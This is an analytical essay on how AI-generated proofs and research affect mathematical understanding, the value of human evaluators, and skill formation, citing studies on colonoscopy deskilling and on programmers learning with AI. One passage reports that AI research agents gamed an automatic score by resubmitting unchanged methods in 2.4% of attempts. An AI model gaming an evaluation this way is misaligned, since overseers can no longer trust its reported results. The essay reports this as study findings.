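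People also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He took the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the second list goes up in equal steps. This brought him no closer to a proof, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

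Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the problem solvers and didn't want to suggest that their attitude is wrong. If he is right, the medallists cannot speak for the whole profession when they call insight its primary goal. A mathematician who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true gets most of what she wants from a correct proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

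Collas, of Kyoto University, calls understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its "residue". He points out that referees have always both looked for errors and helped their field digest a result by working out how it fits with what people already know. Lean takes over only the search for errors. Francesco Fournier-Facio, for example, had to follow the argument of OpenAI's August paper on groups to recognise the earlier ideas in it.

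However, a human's proof in an unread journal adds nothing to the field's understanding, so Collas goes too far when he treats it as a special fault of machines that their proofs add nothing until someone has worked through them. Machine-written proofs may also contain a good deal worth understanding. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" (Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*).

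### Illusions of understanding

Scientists may not notice when they have stopped understanding their own work. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) warn of this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They draw on experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to explain them, and then lowered their ratings. People also tend to think they understand something better when they know others understand it. A researcher whose AI tool gives her good answers could easily mistake its abilities for her own knowledge.

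Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Researchers may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those their AI tools can test. They may also believe that a tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett fear that if many laboratories use the same tools, scientists could produce more while understanding less.

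They infer these dangers mostly from research on how people think and how science works, not from measurements in laboratories that use AI. The experiments with zips also count against relying on human judges. If people overestimate their own understanding, a referee's feeling that she understands a proof is weak evidence that it is correct. The mathematicians who accepted Kempe's proof presumably felt they understood it. Asking a referee to explain the argument to another expert would test her understanding better than asking whether she followed it.

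### The case for accepting results nobody understands

Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. A child with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her, even if she knows nothing about the retina. By the same reasoning, if independent programs have checked a formal proof and specialists have confirmed that it proves the intended statement, people are justified in believing the theorem. They may have better grounds for it than for many theorems that two tired referees approved.

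In medicine, people can die while doctors wait to learn why a treatment works. In 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon, gave six different treatments to twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in the 1790s, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships. Chemists identified vitamin C, the nutrient that prevents scurvy, only around 1930, more than a century later.

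Doctors accept evidence that a treatment works even when nobody can fully explain it. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research on modafinil, a drug that keeps people with narcolepsy awake, though researchers don't fully understand how. They worry that people may stop understanding science. But they also ask whether we would accept a cure for cancer that trials had verified and nobody could explain, and few patients would refuse one.

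Explanation can also come after discovery. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used AI to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a calculation built from polynomials. Anyone who can do the algebra can check the counterexample without knowing how the search worked. Collas observes that mathematicians then began to ask what they could learn from it about the conjecture. Similarly, within days of OpenAI's August release, people on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians, were discussing the key new ideas in its proof about groups. These discussions could start only because the results were public.

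Writing an explanation may not take long. Mint reports that Tristan Buckmaster apologised for the poor presentation of the AI-generated proofs he and Alpöge released in September, saying they would have preferred to spend weeks making them readable. Weeks would be a short delay for such important results, though Buckmaster and Alpöge knew the subject unusually well. AI systems may also get better at explaining proofs, which would let people understand more results with less effort.

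Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen considers expertise selective, so he thinks building on a formally verified machine proof gives mathematicians another tool without taking anything away. His employer develops systems that produce such proofs, but his description of what mathematicians have long done is accurate.

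### Relying on a result

Relying on a result means using it as it stands, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that has passed its trials or a mathematician cites a theorem. Both need to know what the result covers, but not why it works. The four-colour theorem, for example, assumes that every country is in one piece. A cartographer who must give a country and its distant territories the same colour may need a fifth colour, although the theorem is correct. She can avoid wrongly assuming that four are enough by reading the theorem's statement carefully, without knowing anything about the proof.

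A clinical trial cannot state every condition its result depends on, as a theorem does. In the 1860s the British navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes to prevent scurvy. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C, but nobody knew then that vitamin C prevents the disease. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, which hid the problem until crews on long polar expeditions fell ill. The old evidence about lemons was still good, but people had applied it to a different fruit because they thought the acid prevented scurvy.

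An AI-designed drug could fail in the same way. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients in a trial recover with the drug and 400 of 1,000 recover without it, and all of them are between 20 and 60 years old. A doctor can reasonably prescribe the drug to a 45-year-old, but the trial gives her far less reason to prescribe the same dose to an 85-year-old with failing kidneys. If a pharmacologist knows that the kidneys clear the drug from the blood, he can advise a lower dose. The doctor doesn't need to understand the mechanism, but her prescribing is safer if someone does. If nobody does, she should prescribe the drug only under conditions close to those of the trial.

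A person who relies on a theorem has to understand its statement, and someone has to have good evidence that the proof checker works. Empirical results require more caution, because without an explanation nobody can be sure which changes in circumstances would affect the result.

### Building on a result

A mathematician can also build on a theorem by using it as a step in a longer proof. If she uses it exactly as stated, she is still only relying on it, as Dongryul Kim did with OpenAI's special case of the Hodge conjecture. The danger then is that the theorem's proof might be wrong, and a good formal proof would remove that danger.

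Adapting a method requires understanding which parts of it work. When Heawood found the error in Kempe's proof, he saw that part of the argument was sound and used it to prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken later used a more developed version of the same method. Kempe's false proof was more useful to other mathematicians than many correct ones because they could see which part of it worked. If Heawood had only had a program that rejected the proof, he would not have known which part he could reuse.

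Formal proofs can also help mathematicians adapt a result. A mathematician who wonders whether a theorem needs one of its conditions can delete the condition from the Lean code and see which steps fail. This shows her where the proof uses the condition, though another proof might not need it. She could also ask an AI system to prove the stronger version of the theorem, without the condition, and she might get an answer without understanding either proof. But somebody has to think of the stronger version and have a reason to want it.

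Economists call the ability to use knowledge that others have produced "absorptive capacity." Collas takes from their work the idea that people acquire this ability mainly by doing research themselves. That would explain why a field with few active researchers may get little use from a thousand theorems handed to it. How far this applies to mathematicians with good AI tools is uncertain, because the tools could do some of the absorbing for them. For now, anyone who adapts a method has to understand the part they want to change, or work with someone who does, but they don't have to understand the rest of the proof.

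### Deciding what to study next

Suppose all 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release turn out to be correct, and a department has three doctoral students looking for problems. Checking correctness can rule out bad results, but it wouldn't help the students' supervisor choose which of these correct ones they should work on. She has to judge which might lead to further results, and for that she needs to see what is new in each one and what problems it leaves open.

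Collas describes research as a loop in which people use what they understand to decide where to look, and what they find adds to their understanding. He admits that an AI system might one day choose its own questions and definitions well, but replies that someone would still have to recognise that the choices were good. This is convincing when the aim is for people to understand mathematics, because a question's value then depends partly on what people could learn from it. It is less convincing when the aim is practical. The navy didn't need a theory of nutrition to see that scurvy was worth studying, since its sailors were dying. Similarly, a health ministry can choose which disease to fund research on by counting patients, and leave the choice of experiments to the person or AI system with the best record of success.

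Even then, the ministry would need people who could notice what it was missing. If an AI system proposes only experiments that it can analyse well, its record may look excellent while important questions go unasked. Messeri and Crockett warn that researchers can have the same illusion. A person who understands the field might spot the omission, but she could have blind spots too, so it is better to have several such people who don't all use the same tools.

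Nguyen suggests that the flood of machine proofs may usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. They can't decide that without already understanding some of it. Not every person has to, because Hardwig's layman can trust a specialist to judge which problems are promising, just as he trusts her to judge which theorems are true. But each field needs at least a few people who have studied its new results closely enough to explain what they make possible.

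The Yang–Mills proof shows how much the need to understand a result depends on what someone wants from it. A physicist who only wants to know whether the theory exists can accept the five experts' statement that they are satisfied, if she trusts the formal proof and their reading of its definitions. That statement is of little use to a student who hopes to extend the method to the mass gap. She needs to know which ideas in the 1,147 pages the proof depends on and where they stop working, and she will have to find that out herself unless someone who understands them can tell her.

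## Whether human skill in evaluation grows more valuable

Only a handful of people could help that student, and AI companies keep giving them more to explain. Economists would expect their skill to become more valuable. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, so they need more of its complements, the things they use with it. For example, digital cameras made photographs almost free, and a wedding photographer who once came home with a few hundred pictures may now have to choose from several thousand, which makes her eye for a good picture more important.

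The Digitopoly blog post *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) applied this argument to AI. A doctor predicts how well a treatment will work, then discusses with the patient how he feels about the risks and side effects. If a machine can make the prediction, the doctor's skill at predicting loses value. But when predictions are easier to get, there are more diagnoses, and each one calls for judgment about what to do next.

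Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the economists who developed this argument, found in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complicated settings, the effect of better predictions depends largely on whether they also let people automate the decision. For example, a good referee has more to do when a system only writes proofs, but could have less to do if the system also decides which proofs deserve publication.

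### The kinds of judgment that gain

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide judgment into two skills. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice something worth starting or improving, and payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known. In their model, a worker finds an opportunity to improve her project in each round with probability γ, and she stops when she fails to find one. If each improvement brings a net benefit *M*, the whole process is worth

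V = γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose one researcher has a γ of 0.5 and another has 0.8. If *M* is 1, their projects are worth 1 and 4. If an AI tool triples the benefit of each improvement, their projects are worth 3 and 12. Both researchers are better off, but the gap between them grows from 3 to 9. In the model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool.

Payoff judgment is less certain to become more valuable. A doctor with an AI diagnostic tool tends to put less effort into the diagnosis herself. Her knowledge of how to treat each disease becomes more valuable if diagnoses still get more accurate overall, but less valuable if she relaxes so much that accuracy falls. The judgment of a referee who skims a paper because an AI reviewer has already read it could lose value in the same way.

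These results also depend on what the tool can do. Agrawal and colleagues allow for generative AI that supplies some of both kinds of judgment. If a tool raised both researchers to a γ of 0.8, the difference between them would disappear.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with checking. They compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs to have a person verify the result. More computing power keeps making the work cheaper, but human time limits how cheap verification can get. In their simplest version,

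cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience,

where feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was any good. If two checkers have the same pay and experience, a result that takes five years to prove itself costs sixty times as much to verify as one that takes a month. That seems too high, since nobody spends five years reading. Catalini and colleagues answer that an expert in such a field charges mainly for being responsible for the outcome.

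A company can safely give a task to a machine if the machine costs less than a person and the company is willing to pay to verify its work. Many tasks will meet only the first condition. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert checkers where mistakes are expensive, as in medicine, finance and defence. Where the harm is spread over many people and nobody has to pay for it, companies will use the work without verifying it.

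Much of pure science is closer to the case where nobody pays. A false theorem in an obscure part of number theory costs the company that released it very little, and the referees who might catch it usually work for free. Skill in evaluation can therefore become more valuable to science without anyone paying more for it. The argument is also theoretical, and confirming it would require measuring what evaluators earn and which errors they catch.

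Briggs, a political scientist at the University of Guelph, reaches a similar conclusion about quantitative social science in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*. He expects a lot of the new research to be good, so he thinks journals would be wrong to treat it all as spam. The bottleneck would then be adjudication (deciding which claims to believe) and attention (deciding which to read).

Briggs also points out that when a study took a year, readers could tell that whoever did it thought the question was worth checking. They can tell much less about what a researcher believes when the study took an afternoon, so they have to judge more of it for themselves.

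### What a better judge is worth

Suppose a research group wants to follow up the most promising of a large number of AI-generated results. Animal breeders and personnel psychologists have long used a simple formula for choices like this:

expected gain = *r* × *i*.

The judge's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between her scores and the candidates' true value, so 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfect judgment. The selection intensity, *i*, is how far the chosen candidates' average score is above the average for all candidates. It is about 1.76 when she chooses the top 10% and 2.67 when she chooses the top 1%. The gain is how far the chosen candidates' average true value is above that of all candidates. Both *i* and the gain are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the candidates differ from one another.

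| Share chosen | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 | Benefit of better judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Top 1% | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.53 |

A group that can follow up ten results chooses the top 10% of 100 candidates, but the top 1% if AI produces 1,000. The same improvement in judging is then worth about 50% more for each result the group chooses.

The formula assumes that scores and true values roughly follow bell curves, and the comparison assumes that the extra candidates are as good on average as the original ones. If the larger pool were half a standard deviation worse on average, a judge with an *r* of 0.5 would gain about 0.45 from the wider choice but lose 0.5 from the pool's lower quality, so she would do slightly better with the original hundred.

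The formula's most important assumption is that a judge looks at every candidate. Judging 1,000 candidates takes ten times as long as judging 100 but increases the value of her extra skill by only 50%, so the benefit of that skill per candidate falls by about 85%. If she has time for only 100 of the 1,000 and picks them at random, she is no better off than if there were only 100.

She could instead skim all 1,000. If her accuracy is 0.5 when she reads carefully, she will choose a better ten by skimming 1,000 than by carefully reading 100, as long as her accuracy when skimming is above 0.33. Kevin Buzzard sorted through some of OpenAI's October manuscripts in much this way. The flood of candidates makes an expert much more useful if she can tell a lot from a quick look, but little more useful if she needs a month with each paper, unless somebody else chooses the papers for her.

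Journals and preprint servers also have to decide which claims to let through. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If she examines 1,000 claims and half are true, she accepts 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so 90% of what she accepts is true. If only a tenth are true, she accepts 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of what she accepts is false, although her skill hasn't changed. The table shows what happens if she learns to halve the number of false claims she accepts.

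| Share of all claims that are true | Share true among accepted claims, if she passes 10% of false ones | The same, if she passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

Her improvement matters most when few claims are true. This calculation also assumes that she checks every claim, and that false claims written by AI are no harder to catch than other false claims. If she accepted 20% of the false claims because they were fluently written, and only 10% of all claims were true, a third of the claims she accepted would be true.

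A good judge is worth more when the next step is expensive. Suppose a funder can pay for ten replications at $100,000 each, in a field where a tenth of the claims are true. If it chooses at random, it can expect to confirm one true claim. If it chooses from the claims the judge passed, it can expect to confirm five, or between six and seven if she has halved her false passes. Briggs expects replication with new data to remain a constraint because, unlike processing information, it means dealing with the physical world. If he is right, deciding which claims to replicate will be one of the more valuable things an evaluator does.

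### How reliable expert judges are

Real judges are often less accurate than an optimistic reading of these calculations suggests, and they don't always give the same judgment twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Both sets included the same idea from a recent paper in the researcher's own field, but the participants weren't told that an idea would be repeated.

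The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. A researcher's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that she had really changed her mind. Ratings rose by 0.44 points on average, but this could easily have been chance, so the study is better evidence of noise than of the drift in its title. The researchers' priorities, such as how much weight they gave to originality, stayed about the same.

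A judge's accuracy (*r*) cannot exceed the square root of her reliability, if her errors on different occasions are unrelated. With a reliability of 0.59, *r* can be at most 0.77, and it may be much lower because a judge can be consistently wrong. An *r* of 0.5 would therefore be a respectable score for someone judging early research ideas.

Committees have similar trouble. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, and each would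 have rejected three-quarters of the papers the other accepted. The reviewers did much better than chance, but the outcome for a borderline paper still depended heavily on luck.

If most judges are noisy, an accurate one is rare and valuable. But it takes many judgments with known outcomes to show that she is better than her colleagues, so a journal may not know whom to pay more. Averaging several reviews can also substitute for skill. If half of the variation in a single review is noise, averaging four independent reviews raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the ceiling on accuracy from 0.71 to 0.89. If a journal can find four ordinary referees, they may be as useful as one outstanding referee.

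An AI system that replaces human judges could also make many mistakes and still do better than they do. Briggs says that in political science, statistically significant published estimates are roughly three times as large as those from replications.

### The same AI model with and without a score

Two experiments in 2026 give a better idea of which parts of evaluation humans still do best. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which did well in one and badly in the other.

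Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do research when no automatic test can measure how well they are doing. They gave each agent the central question from one of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of AI usage and a separate budget for running experiments. Researchers who had written the papers were asked to grade the results as conference reviewers would.

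The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Poor engineering was not the reason, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant and what to do next. One was trying to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. It tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

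AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the most damaging ones alongside trivial ones. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The experiment was small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But when the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had many of the same problems. The original agents' papers were both bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised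 a good one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had the same model look for ways to train small AI models out of ten bad habits, such as deceiving users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Five agents worked in parallel to improve a score based on three to five automatic tests for each habit. Each agent proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, received the score and tried again, for up to two days.

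Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the habits, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Researchers' ideas about where to look also gave the agents no measurable advantage in these tests. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores.

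The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not see a score and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people submitted only about four ideas for each habit. Even if both sets of ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, and the tests were perfectly accurate, the best of 150 would be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations.

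Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But it reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The company sees the study as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

The agents could make so many attempts because a program judged every one. People had already done the difficult part of the judging when they decided what the tests should measure. That decision mattered because when agents worked to raise their score on a single test, the gains did not carry over to others. The tests also had to be guarded against cheating. The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

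An agent cannot work this way on a problem that nobody knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research on such problems could look compelling and still contain serious errors that both people and AI agents miss. People are most likely to need a good human judge for these problems, but this is also where it is hardest to tell whether a judge is good.

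### When human skill would stop gaining value

If AI output becomes mostly right, people will have less use for someone who can spot errors. Most of the AI-written proofs in First Proof's own trials failed, but Andrew Sutherland expected most of OpenAI's October manuscripts to be correct or fixable. The problems were different and OpenAI had chosen which results to publish, so comparing the two doesn't fairly measure progress. In the earlier example, if 90% of claims are true, halving the judge's false passes raises the share of true claims among those she accepts by only 0.6 percentage points.

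Screening can even do harm. If 950 of 1,000 claims are true, the judge who passes 10% of false claims keeps out 45 of the 50 false ones but also rejects 95 true ones. Her screening is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim is more than twice as bad as losing a true one. That is probably the case for a claim about a drug, but it may not be for a minor theorem that other mathematicians would check before using.

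More correct results would also give people more to choose from. The selection formula still applies if every candidate is true and they differ only in importance. So as AI systems become more accurate, skill at judging importance could become more valuable and skill at finding errors less so.

Better AI judges could reduce the value of both skills. Suppose an AI judge and a human judge each have an accuracy of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. The best combination of their scores has an accuracy of 0.63, so the human adds 0.13. If the AI judge improves to 0.8, the combination reaches 0.82, and the human adds only 0.02. When the combined scores are used to choose the top 10% of candidates, the human's contribution to the average quality of those chosen falls from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04, even though the human's own accuracy is still 0.5.

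A human evaluator who made the same errors as the machine would add nothing. Brookings, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which consultants followed an AI system's confident but wrong answers because they didn't know the subject well enough to notice the mistakes. Any premium for human evaluation should therefore go to people with expert knowledge, not to everyone who checks AI output.

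People also need to know how good an AI judge is before they can safely replace human judges with it. Testing whether it finds errors in proofs is fairly easy because experts can agree on the right answer, but testing whether it can identify important work may mean waiting years to see which papers matter. Catalini and colleagues say that when AI systems check one another, the amount of work that appears verified can hold steady while its quality falls, because the systems miss the same errors. Human judges who make different mistakes would then be more valuable than people realised.

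Institutions might still pay a person to sign for a result even after machines become better judges than that person. Catalini and colleagues expect markets to reward people and firms that accept liability for what machines produce. The payment would be partly for taking responsibility. A large company could earn much of it because it can afford to pay for mistakes, while an excellent referee with no savings could not.

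### Errors, importance and questions

Skill at finding errors will probably be the first evaluation skill to stop being scarce. Briggs divides adjudication into asking whether a claim is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether the result would hold in new data. He expects machines to be able to do most of the work on the first two soon, because it mainly involves existing information. In mathematics, Lean can already check the steps of a proof. Getting new data will remain slow, but it depends more on money, equipment and fieldwork than on skill at finding errors.

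Skill in judging importance will probably stay scarce for longer than skill in finding errors, because AI reviewers have been worse at it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could not tell which criticisms of their own work mattered most. People are not especially good at judging importance either, but part of the task is deciding what they want from research. Briggs thinks that finding the "best" work unavoidably depends on values, so different readers will need different rankings. A hospital and a theoretical chemist, for example, could reasonably rank the same hundred results in opposite orders.

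An AI system could learn what a particular reader values, though one attempt had disappointing results. Between the two rounds of their study, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the participating researchers' first-round ratings, then used it to choose new ideas for them. The adjusted evaluator agreed better with those ratings, but its selection was no better than the old one after the team corrected for the higher ratings people gave to an idea repeated across rounds.

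Choosing questions is harder to assess because it combines several abilities. The ability to think of plausible questions no longer seems scarce. Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with hypotheses much like the experts', and in Chen and colleagues' study the agents did as well without a human idea as with one. But the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had trouble recognising when a line of work was going nowhere, or when their answer would not satisfy anyone who cared about the question. In the study with automatic tests, people had decided in advance what would count as a good answer. This part of the work, which *The AI Expertise Paradox* in Issues in Science and Technology calls problem framing, may be the hardest to hand over.

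Feedback is also slowest on judgments about what is worth studying. A referee who reports an error in a proof can find out within days whether she was right. An editor may wait years to learn whether a paper mattered. A scientist who chooses between two research programmes may wait a decade for results, and will never learn what the other programme would have produced. AI systems therefore have few clear examples to learn from, so the ability to decide what to study and what would count as success will probably stay scarce the longest.

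People have the same few examples to go on, so it is hard to tell a scientist with good judgment from one who has been lucky. The rewards could go to famous scientists, whether or not they choose well. Many referees are better at catching mistakes than at choosing research programmes, and their skill could lose value even as demand for evaluation grows.

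## How evaluators are trained and rewarded when machines do the producing

Science may produce fewer good judges of research, even if they become more valuable. Scientists rarely take a course in judging other people's work. They learn to do it by doing research themselves, and by the time an editor asks them to referee a paper, they have made many of the mistakes they need to look for. If AI systems take over most of the proofs, analyses and first drafts, newcomers may miss that training.

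A doctoral student in mathematics might begin by proving a small lemma chosen by her supervisor. He asks what happens when one of the quantities is zero, and she finds that her proof fails. She fixes it, and from then on she checks that case in other people's proofs too. After a few hundred corrections like this, she can often sense that a step is wrong before she can say why. Learning to recognize promising problems takes longer. She may spend a year on a question that leads nowhere and watch a colleague's modest lemma become useful in several fields before she trusts her own judgment.

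Psychological research on "desirable difficulties" helps explain why such experience teaches so much. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes findings that people often remember more when practice forces them to recall things, monitor their own work and correct their errors. People may therefore learn less when an AI tool removes this effort.

Reading difficult papers can have a similar effect. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) recalls fighting his way through Jean Bourgain's papers when he was young, until he understood how Bourgain thought. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao warns that a proof polished by AI can be easy to read but hard to learn from, because it presents the difficult steps as routine.

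AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors used to give doctoral students, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*. Supervisors could still assign them, just as schools still teach long division despite calculators. But a solution that a model can produce in an hour no longer counts as new research, so a student has less reason to spend a year finding it.

Some students may not start at all. In autumn 2026, three mathematics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to continue in mathematics since July, and 9% more likely. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề vì AI* puts the first figure at nearly 76%. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey closed just after OpenAI's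 October release, when emotions were high. Many of them may stay, but Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sees some chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

A shortage of evaluators would develop slowly. Suppose a field has 100 experienced evaluators who each work for thirty years, so three or four retire each year. If only half as many replace them, the field will have about 83 after ten years. If a new doctoral student takes eight years to become a dependable referee, a fall in recruitment in 2026 would not reduce the number of referees until about 2034.

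### Experienced doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors performed without the AI after they had become used to it.

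The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma in about one more patient in every seventeen. However, patients and doctors were not randomly assigned, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

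A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the improvement did not last. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the result for this group is uncertain.

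The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish data suggest the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have changed by anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of around 15% or 20% would fit both, though the studies measured different outcomes in different patients.

Both studies are weak evidence about scientific judgement, because a doctor has seconds to notice a polyp and a referee can think about a proof for weeks. The doctors also already had the skill, so the studies don't show much about how doctoral students would acquire one. The closest parallel is a senior referee who has let an AI reviewer find the errors for a year and then has to assess a paper in a field where the AI performs badly.

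### Learning something new with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, and half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, the part of the quiz most like evaluation. People without AI ran into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. That fits the account of how researchers learn to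 judge, but the comparison between types of question was exploratory.

People in the AI group used the assistant in different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
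| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find bugs or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Those who handed over the checking learned the least. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

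Anthropic, which supported the research, calls the participants mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The results may therefore apply more to an established scientist moving into a new field than to a beginner. The experiment also lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the task, whereas a doctorate takes years.

Fan reviews several trials with students that point the same way. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127% without detectably lowering exam scores. In another trial, with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided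 test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains mainly among people who had asked it to explain concepts.

Fan concludes that this research cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. It is even less direct evidence about evaluators, because most of the tests measured whether people could do a task themselves, and no one in the trials had to judge a stranger's finished work. None of the trials followed doctoral students through a thesis. That experiment would matter most here, but it would also take the longest.

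### Teaching judgement directly

Radiologists learn to recognise tumours by studying thousands of images with known diagnoses. If people can learn to evaluate scientific claims in a similar way, without first learning to produce them, universities could teach evaluation directly and worry less about who writes the proofs.

AI could make such training better than students get now. A supervisor could give a student fifty machine-written proofs a term, some with planted errors, and have her mark the first faulty step in each. She would learn the same day whether she was right. A student in a traditional doctorate might referee two or three papers, and often nobody tells her whether she missed anything.

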